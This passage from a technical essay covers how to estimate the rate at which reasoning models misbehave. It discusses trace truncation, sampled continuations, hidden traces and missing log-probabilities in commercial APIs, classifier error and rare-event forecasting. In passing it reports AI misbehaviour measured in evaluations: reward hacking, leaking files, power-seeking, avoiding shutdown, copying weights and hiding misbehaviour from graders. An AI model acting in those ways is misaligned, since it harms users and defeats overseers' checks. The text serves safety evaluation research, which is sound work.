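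In a similar example, Yoon and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at each point in one of its traces and prompted it for an answer and a confidence level. The answer was "Cleisthenes" every time. The stated confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when he was ruled out. Across whole datasets, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily over the trace, and removing behaviours such as exploring alternatives made calibration significantly worse.

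But stated confidence doesn't always improve. Welch and colleagues asked their models whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "yes", renormalised over "yes" and "no". On MathVista, the rejection ratio for this measure rose from 0.473 to 0.557 when they prompted the Instruct version to reason. For the Thinking version it was only 0.291, though still much better than the 0.011 for sequence probability. The result may depend on how the evaluator asks, since a yes-or-no question is cruder than ten confidence ranges.

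Even well-calibrated confidence wouldn't measure propensity. A model might say it is 60% confident that refusing is the right choice and still refuse on every run. That figure would be a reasonable expression of its doubt but a poor estimate of its refusal rate.

### Forcing an answer before the trace ends

If the score saturates because the trace has reached a conclusion, an evaluator could cut the trace before that point. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini Flash 3 in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, to find out what the gap between two answers' logits represents. They needed a score that varied by degree, and they note that the signal saturates once the model has put its answer into words. So they cut each trace at 90% of its length and asked the model to answer the original question from the reasoning so far.

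The questions were visual, such as which of two noisy patches had the higher contrast, or whether a blurred picture contained a certain object. Answers with a larger gap between the logits were more likely to be correct, even among images with the same amount of blur. Accuracy at the cut did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full trace.

Cutting the reasoning at 90% may not work as well elsewhere. In the models that Scalena and colleagues tested, the answer was usually fixed much earlier, so a cut at 90% would often have come too late. A logit gap can also keep changing when the probability barely does. Doubling the gap from 8 to 16, for example, only raises the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9999999, a negligible difference in propensity. An evaluator would have to try several cuts to find where, if anywhere, the probabilities take intermediate values.

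Even a graded probability may be the wrong one to use. Forcing an answer at the cut measures how the model would respond if it had to stop reasoning there. Letting the model continue from the cut many times and counting its final answers instead estimates how often it would reach each answer from that partial trace. The table shows how the two methods relate to the three probabilities.

| Position of the cut | Forcing an answer | Sampling continuations |
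|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | No-thinking probability | Marginal probability |
| Partway through | Answer if reasoning stops at the cut | Answer if reasoning continues normally |
| After the last token | Trace-conditional probability | Trace-conditional probability |

If the evaluator cuts ordinary sampled traces at the same token position, the continuation estimates average out to the marginal, wherever the cut is. The average forced-answer probability equals the no-thinking probability when the cut is at the start and the marginal when it is at the end, but it can take any value at cuts in between. At 90% of the trace, it could be close to the propensity, but the evaluator can only check this by comparing it with complete responses.

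Scalena and colleagues found that a model can assign high probability to a forced answer that differs from the one it eventually gives. In many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, cutting the reasoning early produced an answer that the model later abandoned. These abandoned answers had an average probability of 0.69. The traces containing them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went directly to the final answer.

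Traces on the same problem also tended to abandon the same answers. The sets from two traces typically had an overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Averaging forced answers over many traces might not remove the error, because many of the traces could share it. In a safety evaluation, a model might consider the same harmful plan in most of its traces and later reject it. Forcing an answer before it does would greatly overstate the model's propensity to carry out the plan.

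### Sampling continuations from a partial trace

Sampling continuations avoids this problem but takes far more compute. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used this method to estimate their answer-distribution trajectories, which track the probability of every possible answer over a trace. They sampled 16 continuations at every sixteenth token, with the same sampling settings as the original trace. Sixteen samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points at each position.

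Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, usually sampled 128 continuations, which lowers the maximum standard error to about 4.4 points. They tracked the probability of the correct answer in traces that ended correctly, on AIME 2024 problems that the model didn't always solve. For Qwen3-32B, the probability climbed steadily in only 36% of these traces and fell sharply at some point in 18%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 15% and 41%.

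A model can therefore lean towards one answer, move away from it, and return to it. An evaluator who sampled continuations from a single point in one trace could find a strong leaning that is gone a few hundred tokens later. The estimate would apply only to that partial trace, just as a score taken after one complete trace applies only to that trace.

Continuations are most useful for finding where in a trace a decision arises. If the probability of leaking a file jumps from 5% to 90% over one sentence, that sentence is a good place to look for the cause. Forced answers might miss the jump or misplace it, because they skip the remaining reasoning.

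Estimating the propensity alone doesn't require this much detail. Sampling 16 continuations at every sixteenth token of a 4,000-token trace would produce about 4,000 continuations, averaging roughly 2,000 tokens each. That comes to 8 million tokens for one trace, enough to sample about 2,000 complete responses from the original prompt.

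## What commercial interfaces return

The scoring methods in the last two sections require access that companies often don't give. The evaluator has to write text inside the reasoning block, or at least read token probabilities after the trace. In November 2026, neither was possible with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which returned the answer and, on request, a summary of the reasoning.

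Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models, also hide the trace, though their policies on log-probabilities are less well documented. The current outputs of DeepSeek's and Mistral's own interfaces are unconfirmed, so an evaluator would need to check both before planning a study.

### Hidden traces

In November 2026, OpenAI did not expose raw reasoning tokens. Callers could request a summary of the reasoning, but might first have to verify their organisation for the newest models. The response also included the number of reasoning tokens used, since OpenAI bills for them. The interface either stored the reasoning or returned it encrypted for the caller to send back, so that the model could continue from it.

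Claude works in much the same way, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* as it stood in November 2026. Each thinking block holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and either a readable summary or an empty field. No setting returns the raw text. In October 2025, Anthropic already returned only summaries for its Claude 4 models, but the defaults have since become more restrictive. Models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return the summary by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. For newer models, such as Opus 5.5, the field is empty unless the caller asks for a summary.

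In May 2026, Google returned only the final output by default and provided summaries on request, according to *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of its guide. An earlier edition from July 2025, *Gemini の思考*, describes these summaries as synthesised versions of the model's raw thoughts. For Grok, SpaceXSI's *Model Capabilities* (xAI's documentation now uses the name SpaceXSI) describes returning the trace as encrypted content. That edition is undated, but it is probably more recent than the June 2026 edition because it covers Grok 4.7 rather than Grok 4.3.

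### The loss of log-probabilities

An interface could hide the trace and still return the log-probabilities of the answer tokens. The evaluator would then have the trace-conditional probability without being able to read the trace, and could average it over many runs to estimate the propensity. But companies have mostly withheld these log-probabilities as well.

In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread from August 2025 or later on OpenAI's developer forum, a user said that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first. Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its cloud service that hosts OpenAI's models, supports this for later models. In May 2026, it listed log-probabilities among the features that reasoning models did not support, along with temperature and "logit_bias", which raises or lowers the logit of a chosen token.

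GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was a partial exception on OpenAI's own interface. Users could get log-probabilities for the answer if they set reasoning effort to "none". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a forum post from December 2025 or later, one user reported getting log-probabilities for nine tokens with the prompt "Hello!", but an empty list when they required the reply to follow a fixed JSON format. This is inconvenient for evaluators because a fixed format is an obvious way to put the label at a known position.

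Reports about GPT-5.2 were less consistent. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the first user reported that requests that had worked until a few days earlier now produced server errors. Another user then got the log-probability of the sampled token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, but could get two or more of the most likely tokens at each position only from GPT-5.1. Someone else later got 20 tokens per position from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. Microsoft's version dates for these models place the later tests in March 2026 or after.

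The failures look more like faults than a change of policy, because the interface returned a general server error. According to the same thread, requests for unsupported features get a specific message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Whatever the cause, a score is much less useful without the alternatives' probabilities. If the model samples "B" with a probability of 0.9 and the interface returns no other probabilities, the evaluator knows only that "A" has a probability of at most 0.1.

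As of November 2026, OpenAI's documentation for its newest models, *Using GPT-6.2*, tells developers to remove every log-probability setting from their requests, in both the older and newer interfaces. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests with reasoning effort set to "none". Evaluators therefore can't read these models' answer probabilities after a reasoning trace, or score the models with reasoning switched off instead.

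Google has repeatedly changed access to log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread from the time of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, one user hit a daily limit after three requests with log-probabilities, and another got an error saying that the model didn't support them. By December 2025, a user posting in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* had spent almost a year trying to use the feature, and described access as coming and going between Google's two interfaces.

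The latest information also comes from the forum. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but the two newer models did not. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that Google had intentionally stopped returning them for 3.X models. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, posted in June 2026, also found no log-probability settings in Google's newer interface. These reports make a deliberate removal likely, but they are weaker evidence than official documentation.

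Anthropic's example responses contain thinking blocks and text blocks but no log-probabilities. The evidence on xAI is inconclusive. The software company Pydantic documents a setting in its Python library that requests log-probabilities from xAI models for up to 20 tokens per position, but this doesn't show that the current reasoning models return them. In Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* (April 2026), an example response from Grok 4.1 has an empty log-probability field, but the example request didn't ask for log-probabilities.

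### Supplying a trace

To score a chosen answer after a chosen reasoning trace, a caller would have to insert both into the model's turn and then get the answer's probability, but Anthropic and OpenAI block the insertion.

Anthropic ignores any text that a caller adds to an empty thinking field, because its server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy. Callers also can't edit or rearrange the thinking blocks in the latest response. From Claude 4.6 onwards, the interface rejects "prefill", text that a caller writes to begin the model's reply, so callers can't append "The answer is" and read what comes next. On several of the newest models, the interface may also reject the request if the caller has changed anything earlier in the conversation.

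OpenAI lets callers write assistant messages into the conversation history but keeps the reasoning encrypted. Starting with GPT-6.2, the interface discards a block of reasoning if the caller inserts or edits anything before it. A caller therefore can't take the reasoning produced for a prompt with a hint and attach it to the same prompt without the hint, as Macar and colleagues did with an open model.

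Forcing a tool call does not get around these limits. An evaluator could define one tool for leaking a file and another for declining, then force the model to call one of them. But on Claude models that accept forced tool use, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block, so the evaluator would be measuring the probability without thinking, even with thinking turned on. Some of the newest models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced tool use.

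Thinking can also turn off without an error. If a caller changes the thinking setting partway through a turn, for example between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's interface disables thinking for that request. Anthropic recommends checking the response for thinking blocks, but a missing block may be normal because newer Claude models can skip thinking, depending on the prompt. The evaluator should keep responses where the model itself skipped thinking, since its marginal probability includes those empty traces.

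Even when the reasoning is encrypted, an evaluator should be able to sample different continuations from one partial trace without reading it. When a model calls a tool, it pauses, and the caller sends back the tool's result along with the encrypted reasoning. The evaluator could send the same result many times to sample continuations, or change the new result, which comes after the reasoning, to see how this affects the outcome. The method only works at points where the model calls a tool.

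### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI cites distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a reason for some of its restrictions. Reasoning traces are especially valuable for this. DeepSeek, for example, trained small reasoning models on outputs from R1. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning when a caller switches to another model family, a less capable model, or a different user or organisation, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". This only explains why callers can't move encrypted reasoning between models. Preventing distillation would also be a reason to hide the text, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its November 2026 guide.

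Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify what kind. Several of its models may refuse requests to reproduce their reasoning in the answer, and the interface labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". In May 2026, Microsoft warned that trying to extract raw reasoning by any means other than the summary setting could breach its acceptable use policy and lead to suspension. This could affect an evaluator who simply asks a model to repeat its reasoning.

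OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* raises a different concern, which is that raw traces might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. The open gpt-oss models give developers the full trace for analysis and safety research, but OpenAI advises them not to show it to end users. These reasons for hiding traces from the public apply much less well to researchers.

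OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation only lists log-probabilities as unsupported, and the reply about Gemini says only that their absence is intended. Forum users have offered their own explanations. One in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* thinks OpenAI dropped the feature because it would have to hide the probabilities of special tokens. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* suspects that log-probabilities make it too easy to see that identical requests give different results.

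Both are guesses by outsiders. Preventing distillation is another plausible motive, since the probabilities of several tokens give someone copying the model more information than one sampled token does. The companies haven't given that as their reason here.

### Which probabilities each level of access allows

An evaluator's access can be sorted into four levels. The table shows which of the three probabilities the evaluator can estimate at each one.

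| Access | No-thinking probability | Trace-conditional probability | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text only | By sampling, if reasoning can be turned off | No | Yes, from the sampled rate |
| Answer text with answer-token log-probabilities | From the log-probabilities, if reasoning can be turned off | Only for traces the model has just written, and only if the interface returns log-probabilities with reasoning on | Yes, from the sampled rate or, where the previous column applies, by averaging over traces |
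| Visible trace without scoring of chosen text | By sampling, if reasoning can be turned off | Not directly, though the trace often shows which answer it reached | Yes, from the sampled rate |
| Open weights | Yes, for any answer | Yes, for any trace and answer | Yes, from the sampled rate or by averaging over traces |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are at the first level. A summary of the reasoning doesn't move them to a higher level, because it gives no probabilities. Neither model lets the caller turn reasoning off, so an evaluator can estimate only one of the three quantities, the marginal, which is fortunately also the propensity.

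GPT-5.1 was at the second level only with its reasoning off, so its log-probabilities gave the no-thinking probability. Even a full implementation of this level that returned the 20 most likely tokens would give only an upper bound for a label outside that list. If the 20th token had a probability of 0.0002, the label's probability could be anything up to that. The list is accurate enough when the behaviour is common, but it can't distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a billion.

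At the third level, the visible trace helps the evaluator understand a result by showing, for example, whether the model identified a conflict or when it reached an answer. Running the same trace through an open model would give the open model's probability for the answer, not the original model's.

Researchers with access to open weights can make all the measurements in the earlier sections, including scoring an answer the model didn't choose, but they still need to sample traces.

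Closed interfaces also limit sampling settings. GPT-6.2 doesn't support temperature or top-p, and the newest Claude models reject any temperature other than the default. Evaluators therefore can't test how a propensity varies with temperature. The advantage is that they measure the rate under the same sampling settings that other callers get.

Anthropic's default top-p on these models is 0.99, so if a refusal had a probability of 0.995 after every trace, the sampler would never pick the harmful answer.

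### Why a summary can't replace the trace

An evaluator who has only a summary of the reasoning might substitute it for the original trace, with an open model or in a new prompt, and then score the answer. This would work only if the summary had the same effect on the answer as the original reasoning.

Different traces can also have the same summary. Let s be the summary. The probability of answer a, given that summary, is an average over the traces that could have produced it:

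P(a | x, s) = Σ_z P(z | x, s) × p(a | x, z)

Suppose a summary reads "The model weighed the benefits and risks of leaking the file". Half of the reasoning traces that could have produced it give leaking a probability of 0.001, and the other half give it 0.99, so the average is about 0.50. Putting the summary into the context makes the model predict an answer after that one sentence. The resulting probability could be anywhere from near 0 to near 1, because this doesn't average over the traces.

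The summary could also remove or add the cues that cause saturation. If it leaves out the trace's final decision, the answer will seem less settled than it was. If it states a tentative decision too firmly, it will push the answer's probability towards 0 or 1.

The wording of the summaries is also a problem, because Anthropic has a different model write them and the thinking model never receives them. A summary could therefore affect the thinking model as weakly as Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences did, though they didn't test summaries.

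OpenAI warns in its developer guidance that when GPT-6.2 loses access to its earlier reasoning partway through a conversation, answer quality can decline and the model may use more tokens repeating work. This can happen even when the visible messages are still in the context, so the hidden reasoning must contain useful information that those messages lack. A good summary might preserve some of that information, but an evaluator can't check how much without seeing the original reasoning.

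Summaries are still useful for interpreting sampled responses. If a model leaks a file in 12 of 100 runs, its summaries may suggest which considerations came up in those 12. These are only clues, since a summary may leave out whatever determined the answer. Microsoft notes that its interface doesn't produce a summary for every step or request, even with summaries turned on.

### Open models and reasoning-off modes as stand-ins

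Open models are best for studying how answer probabilities behave, because researchers can inspect and change their traces. The same mechanism probably applies to closed models. The answer is often already determined by the end of a long trace, so the answer tokens' probabilities are likely to saturate near 1 in closed models too.

The numbers measured on open models are much less likely to hold for closed ones. In Ri and colleagues' safety tests, thinking shifted open models in different directions, and Scalena and colleagues found that confidence jumped much earlier in Gemma's traces than in gpt-oss-20b's. If open models differ this much from one another, an evaluator has little basis for using one to estimate a closed model's propensity.

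A commercial service can also do more than run a single trace. OpenAI's "pro" mode combines additional model work to produce the final answer, and the model may reason more or less depending on the task. An experiment on one uninterrupted trace from an open model doesn't reproduce this, so its results could differ from the service's behaviour even if the underlying models were very similar.

Using the closed model itself with reasoning turned off avoids the difference between models, but it still measures the no-thinking probability. Turning reasoning off can also change how the model responds. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text when thinking is disabled. An evaluator who counted harmful actions by looking for real tool calls would miss those cases. In documentation that postdates Gemini 3, Google Cloud says that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still include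 reasoning-style text in its output when its thinking budget is zero.

The option to turn off reasoning is disappearing from the newest models. In June 2026, xAI's *Model Capabilities* listed a setting that turned off reasoning in Grok 4.3, but callers can't turn it off in Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7. Several Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, also have no such setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets callers turn off reasoning at lower effort levels, and Sonnet 5.5 has a similar setting that removes the thinking at the start of a response.

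An evaluator who wants a no-thinking score for one of the restricted models would therefore have to use an older or smaller relative. The score would then reflect the differences between the two models as well as the difference between thinking and not thinking. The evaluator could check whether the result transfers only by sampling the restricted model with its normal reasoning, and those samples would already measure the propensity on the prompts used.

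## Measuring propensity from sampled outcomes

The direct way to measure a propensity is to sample complete responses and report the fraction that show the behaviour, which works even on closed models. The main drawback is that sampling takes a lot of compute, and far more when the behaviour is rare.

### From responses to a rate

For a single prompt, an evaluator would:

1. Fix the prompt, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the token limit.
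2. Sample n complete responses, each in a new conversation.
3. Sort every response into a category, using rules written in advance.
4. Divide the number of responses that show the behaviour by n, and report this rate with an interval.

If a model leaks a file in 12 of 100 runs, the sampled rate is 12% and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 6% to 20%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails for rare behaviours. If the behaviour never occurs in 100 runs, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, even though 100 clean runs can't prove that the rate is exactly 0.

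A confidence interval for an average over prompts also has to account for the choice of prompts. Suppose a model always leaks on 10 of 100 prompts, never leaks on the other 90, and answers each prompt 100 times. Treating the 10,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But if the evaluator wants to know the rate on similar prompts, the effective sample size is 100 and the standard error is 3 percentage points.

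In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used direct sampling on a large scale with reasoning models. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next response. A grader model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three GPT-5-series releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale.

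The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training) called "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, for example in how tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Even a precise sampled rate can therefore be wrong about deployment if the test conditions differ.

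### Deciding what counts

Responses that are neither harmful nor a refusal, such as questions, incoherent text and unfinished answers, need categories of their own. An evaluator can then measure separately how often the model resolves a conflict and, when it does, how often it chooses harm, as Jaipersaud and Creager did.

A two-way classification can hide incoherent responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to score responses from 0 to 100 for coherence and for an unwanted trait such as sycophancy. They counted a response as an event only if both scores were at least 50. This definition is sensible, but the remaining responses include incoherent ones, so their share isn't the rate of good behaviour.

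For a reasoning model, the rules also have to specify which text to judge. The model might discuss leaking a file in detail in its reasoning, then decline to do it. To measure what the model does, the classifier should judge only the final answer and any actions.

Classifier mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

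s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the classifier catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. It will then flag about 0.11% of responses, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags will be false. In principle, the evaluator could correct for this by solving for the true rate, but a small error in the false-positive rate would swamp the result.

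Having people read the flagged responses is better. This classifier would flag about 33 of 30,000 responses, which is few enough to read. Reading them removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the classifier missed. The evaluator can estimate s by testing the classifier on known examples of the behaviour, though a model that hides its misbehaviour could produce cases unlike those examples.

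Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so the two rates are comparable. But agreement between the rates doesn't show that either is correct, since they would still agree if the graders had missed half the cases in both sets.

### The cost of rare behaviour

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent responses all avoid it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

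If a model shows a behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000, a thousand samples will contain no examples of it about 90% of the time. The chance of seeing none in n samples is about e^(−np), where p is the probability of the behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need e^(−np) to equal 0.05, so np has to be about 3 and n about 30,000. If each reasoning trace has 5,000 tokens, that comes to 150 million tokens for one prompt.

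By the same calculation, if the true rate were above 3/n, an evaluator would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in n samples. Seeing none therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate, a result known as the rule of three.

| Responses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Upper bound if there are no events | Tokens, at 5,000 per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 5 million |
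| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 50 million |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 150 million |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.003% | 500 million |

The bound assumes a perfect classifier. If the classifier detects only a fraction s of real cases, the bound after zero flags is 3/(s × n), so missing half of them doubles the bound.

Williams and colleagues compared rates by dividing them, so they needed a nonzero rate even for categories with no events. They used Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate of K events in N responses as (K + ½) / (N + 1). For zero events in 1,000 responses this gives 0.05%, which is a reasonable single estimate, but the upper bound of 0.3% is six times as high.

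Measuring a behaviour's rate takes far more samples than observing it once. One event in 30,000 responses gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. The evaluator needs about 100 events to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate. For a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, that means a million responses and 5 billion tokens. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a consistent figure of about 10 million runs for a probability of 1 in 100,000.

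Under saturation, reading answer probabilities instead of counting answers would hardly reduce these numbers.

Some models that look safe in ordinary tests do show such rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it answered each once at temperature 0. When it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. None of the five was a reasoning model, but the result shows that testing one response per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully.

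### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Deployment also involves many more prompts than an evaluation, and a few of them may be unusually risky. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast that risk from a small set of prompts. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour, which is the model's propensity on that prompt.

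In their main experiments, models wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, designed to get harmful instructions from Claude models. Jones and colleagues used three proxies for the elicitation probability:

- **A specific output:** the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This takes one forward pass but ignores every other way of giving the same information.
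- **A keyword:** the probability of one important word in that sentence, given the prompt and the earlier words of the sentence. This is just as cheap, but it represents a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the model's reply.
- **Repeated sampling:** the share of sampled responses that contain the keyword anywhere. This is the closest to what they wanted to measure, and the most expensive.

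Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extremes tend towards. In that tail, the log of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to estimate the highest score among a larger number of prompts.

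For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least e⁻²⁰ (about 2 in a billion), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least e⁻¹⁶ (about 1 in 10 million). The exponent shrank by a fifth when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If the straight line continues, it will shrink by a fifth with each further tenfold increase, to 12.8 for 10,000 prompts and 10.24 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is about e^(−10.24), or 4 in 100,000.

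Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For harmful instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all their combinations of evaluation and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

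They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude. They forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one response, and that error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. Their method was more accurate than the log-normal method on both forecasts.

Another set of experiments used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The prompts varied in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The forecasts were less useful for choosing which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time,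 and 79% when the two differed by more than a factor of 100.

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source. Real users might write different prompts, and attackers might adapt theirs to the model.

### Redoing the forecasts for a reasoning model

Most of these results relied on log-probabilities. The 86% figure did not come from the repeated-sampling experiment, which used only 10,000 prompts, too few to test a forecast for 90,000. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, could give the impression that it did, because it mentions only sampling as a way to get the elicitation probabilities.

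The table shows how Jones and colleagues obtained each probability and what would have to change for a model that reasons first.

| Forecast | How they obtained the probabilities | With a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk and overall risk of harmful instructions | Log-probability of a fixed sentence | Sample complete responses and classify the answers |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | Log-probability of a keyword after the start of the sentence | Sample complete responses and classify the answers |
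| Misaligned multiple-choice answers | Log-probability of a letter after "My answer is option (" | Sample traces, then count the letters or average their probabilities |
| Any response with the keyword | Share of 100 or 500 sampled responses | Same method, applied only to the text after the trace |

The multiple-choice prompts already contained the start of the model's answer. Using this format on a reasoning model with an empty trace would give the probability of an answer without thinking. Even an accurate forecast of that probability's highest value would not predict how likely the model is to give the answer after reasoning.

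The sampling experiment is therefore the best guide to whether the method could work for reasoning models. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The average error on the probability scale was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Using the highest rate in the evaluation set as the forecast gave larger errors of 0.47 orders of magnitude and 0.29 on the probability scale.

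The error of 0.17 isn't comparable to the 1.7 for fixed sentences, because the sampling experiment covered a much narrower range of probabilities, which limited how large the errors could be. A fixed sentence can have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, whereas the lowest nonzero rate that 100 samples can produce is 1%.

Sampling also creates problems for the fit. A prompt with no events has a sampled rate of 0, which has no finite score, so the method needs at least ten prompts on which the behaviour occurs. The ten highest sampled rates will also tend to be too high, partly through luck. If 1,000 prompts all had a true rate of 1% and the evaluator sampled each one 100 times, the highest sampled rate would typically be 5% or 6%. Sampling the top prompts again and using only the new responses would remove most of this bias.

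With 5,000-token traces, sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take 500 million tokens. Jones and colleagues suggest saving compute by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. The evaluator would still have to check that the straight line holds for a reasoning model's marginal probabilities, because the main evidence for it is that it fitted the data in their experiments.

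### Learning from inputs or models where the behaviour is common

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate rare events with fewer samples. The evaluator samples from a different distribution, q, in which the event is more common, and gives each sample a weight to correct for the change. For responses y to a prompt x, the propensity is the average over samples from q of

[P(y | x) / q(y | x)] × 1[y shows the behaviour]

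If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under q as under the original model, it counts for one-thousandth of an event.

Wu and Hilton applied the idea to inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave transformers with one, two or four layers random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They used about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

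Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extrapolating into its tail was less accurate, but still better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton used temperature 0, so each prompt always produced the same answer and all the randomness came from the input. A reasoning model can reach different answers from the same prompt. Wu and Hilton also note that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches of generated text rather than a single token.

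Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete responses. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models but didn't test it on them.

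Long traces are a serious obstacle because the weight multiplies together a probability ratio for every token. If each token is 1% more likely under the original model than under the unsafe one, a 200-token response has a weight of about 7, but a 5,000-token trace has a weight of about 4 × 10²¹. In practice, some tokens will be more likely and others less, so the differences partly cancel, but the weights still vary more as the text gets longer, and a few samples can dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tries to control this by training the unsafe version to stay close to the original. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The tests covered only GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, neither of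 which is a reasoning model.

It could help to let the unsafe version write only the first part of a response and then switch to the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, so that only the first part affects the weight. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity-theft example, the first sentence of the trace largely determined whether the model complied. Steering only that sentence might be enough in such cases, but would help less when the model decides late in the trace.

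A 2026 proposal replaces the weights with extrapolation. The evaluator takes a related model in which the behaviour is common, such as a version with less safety training, and blends its logits with the original model's at every token. The evaluator then measures how often the behaviour occurs at several blends and extends the trend to the original model alone. For example, if the rate is 10% when the original model makes up 40% of the blend, 1% at 60%, and 0.1% at 80%, a straight line on a log scale predicts 0.01% at 100%.

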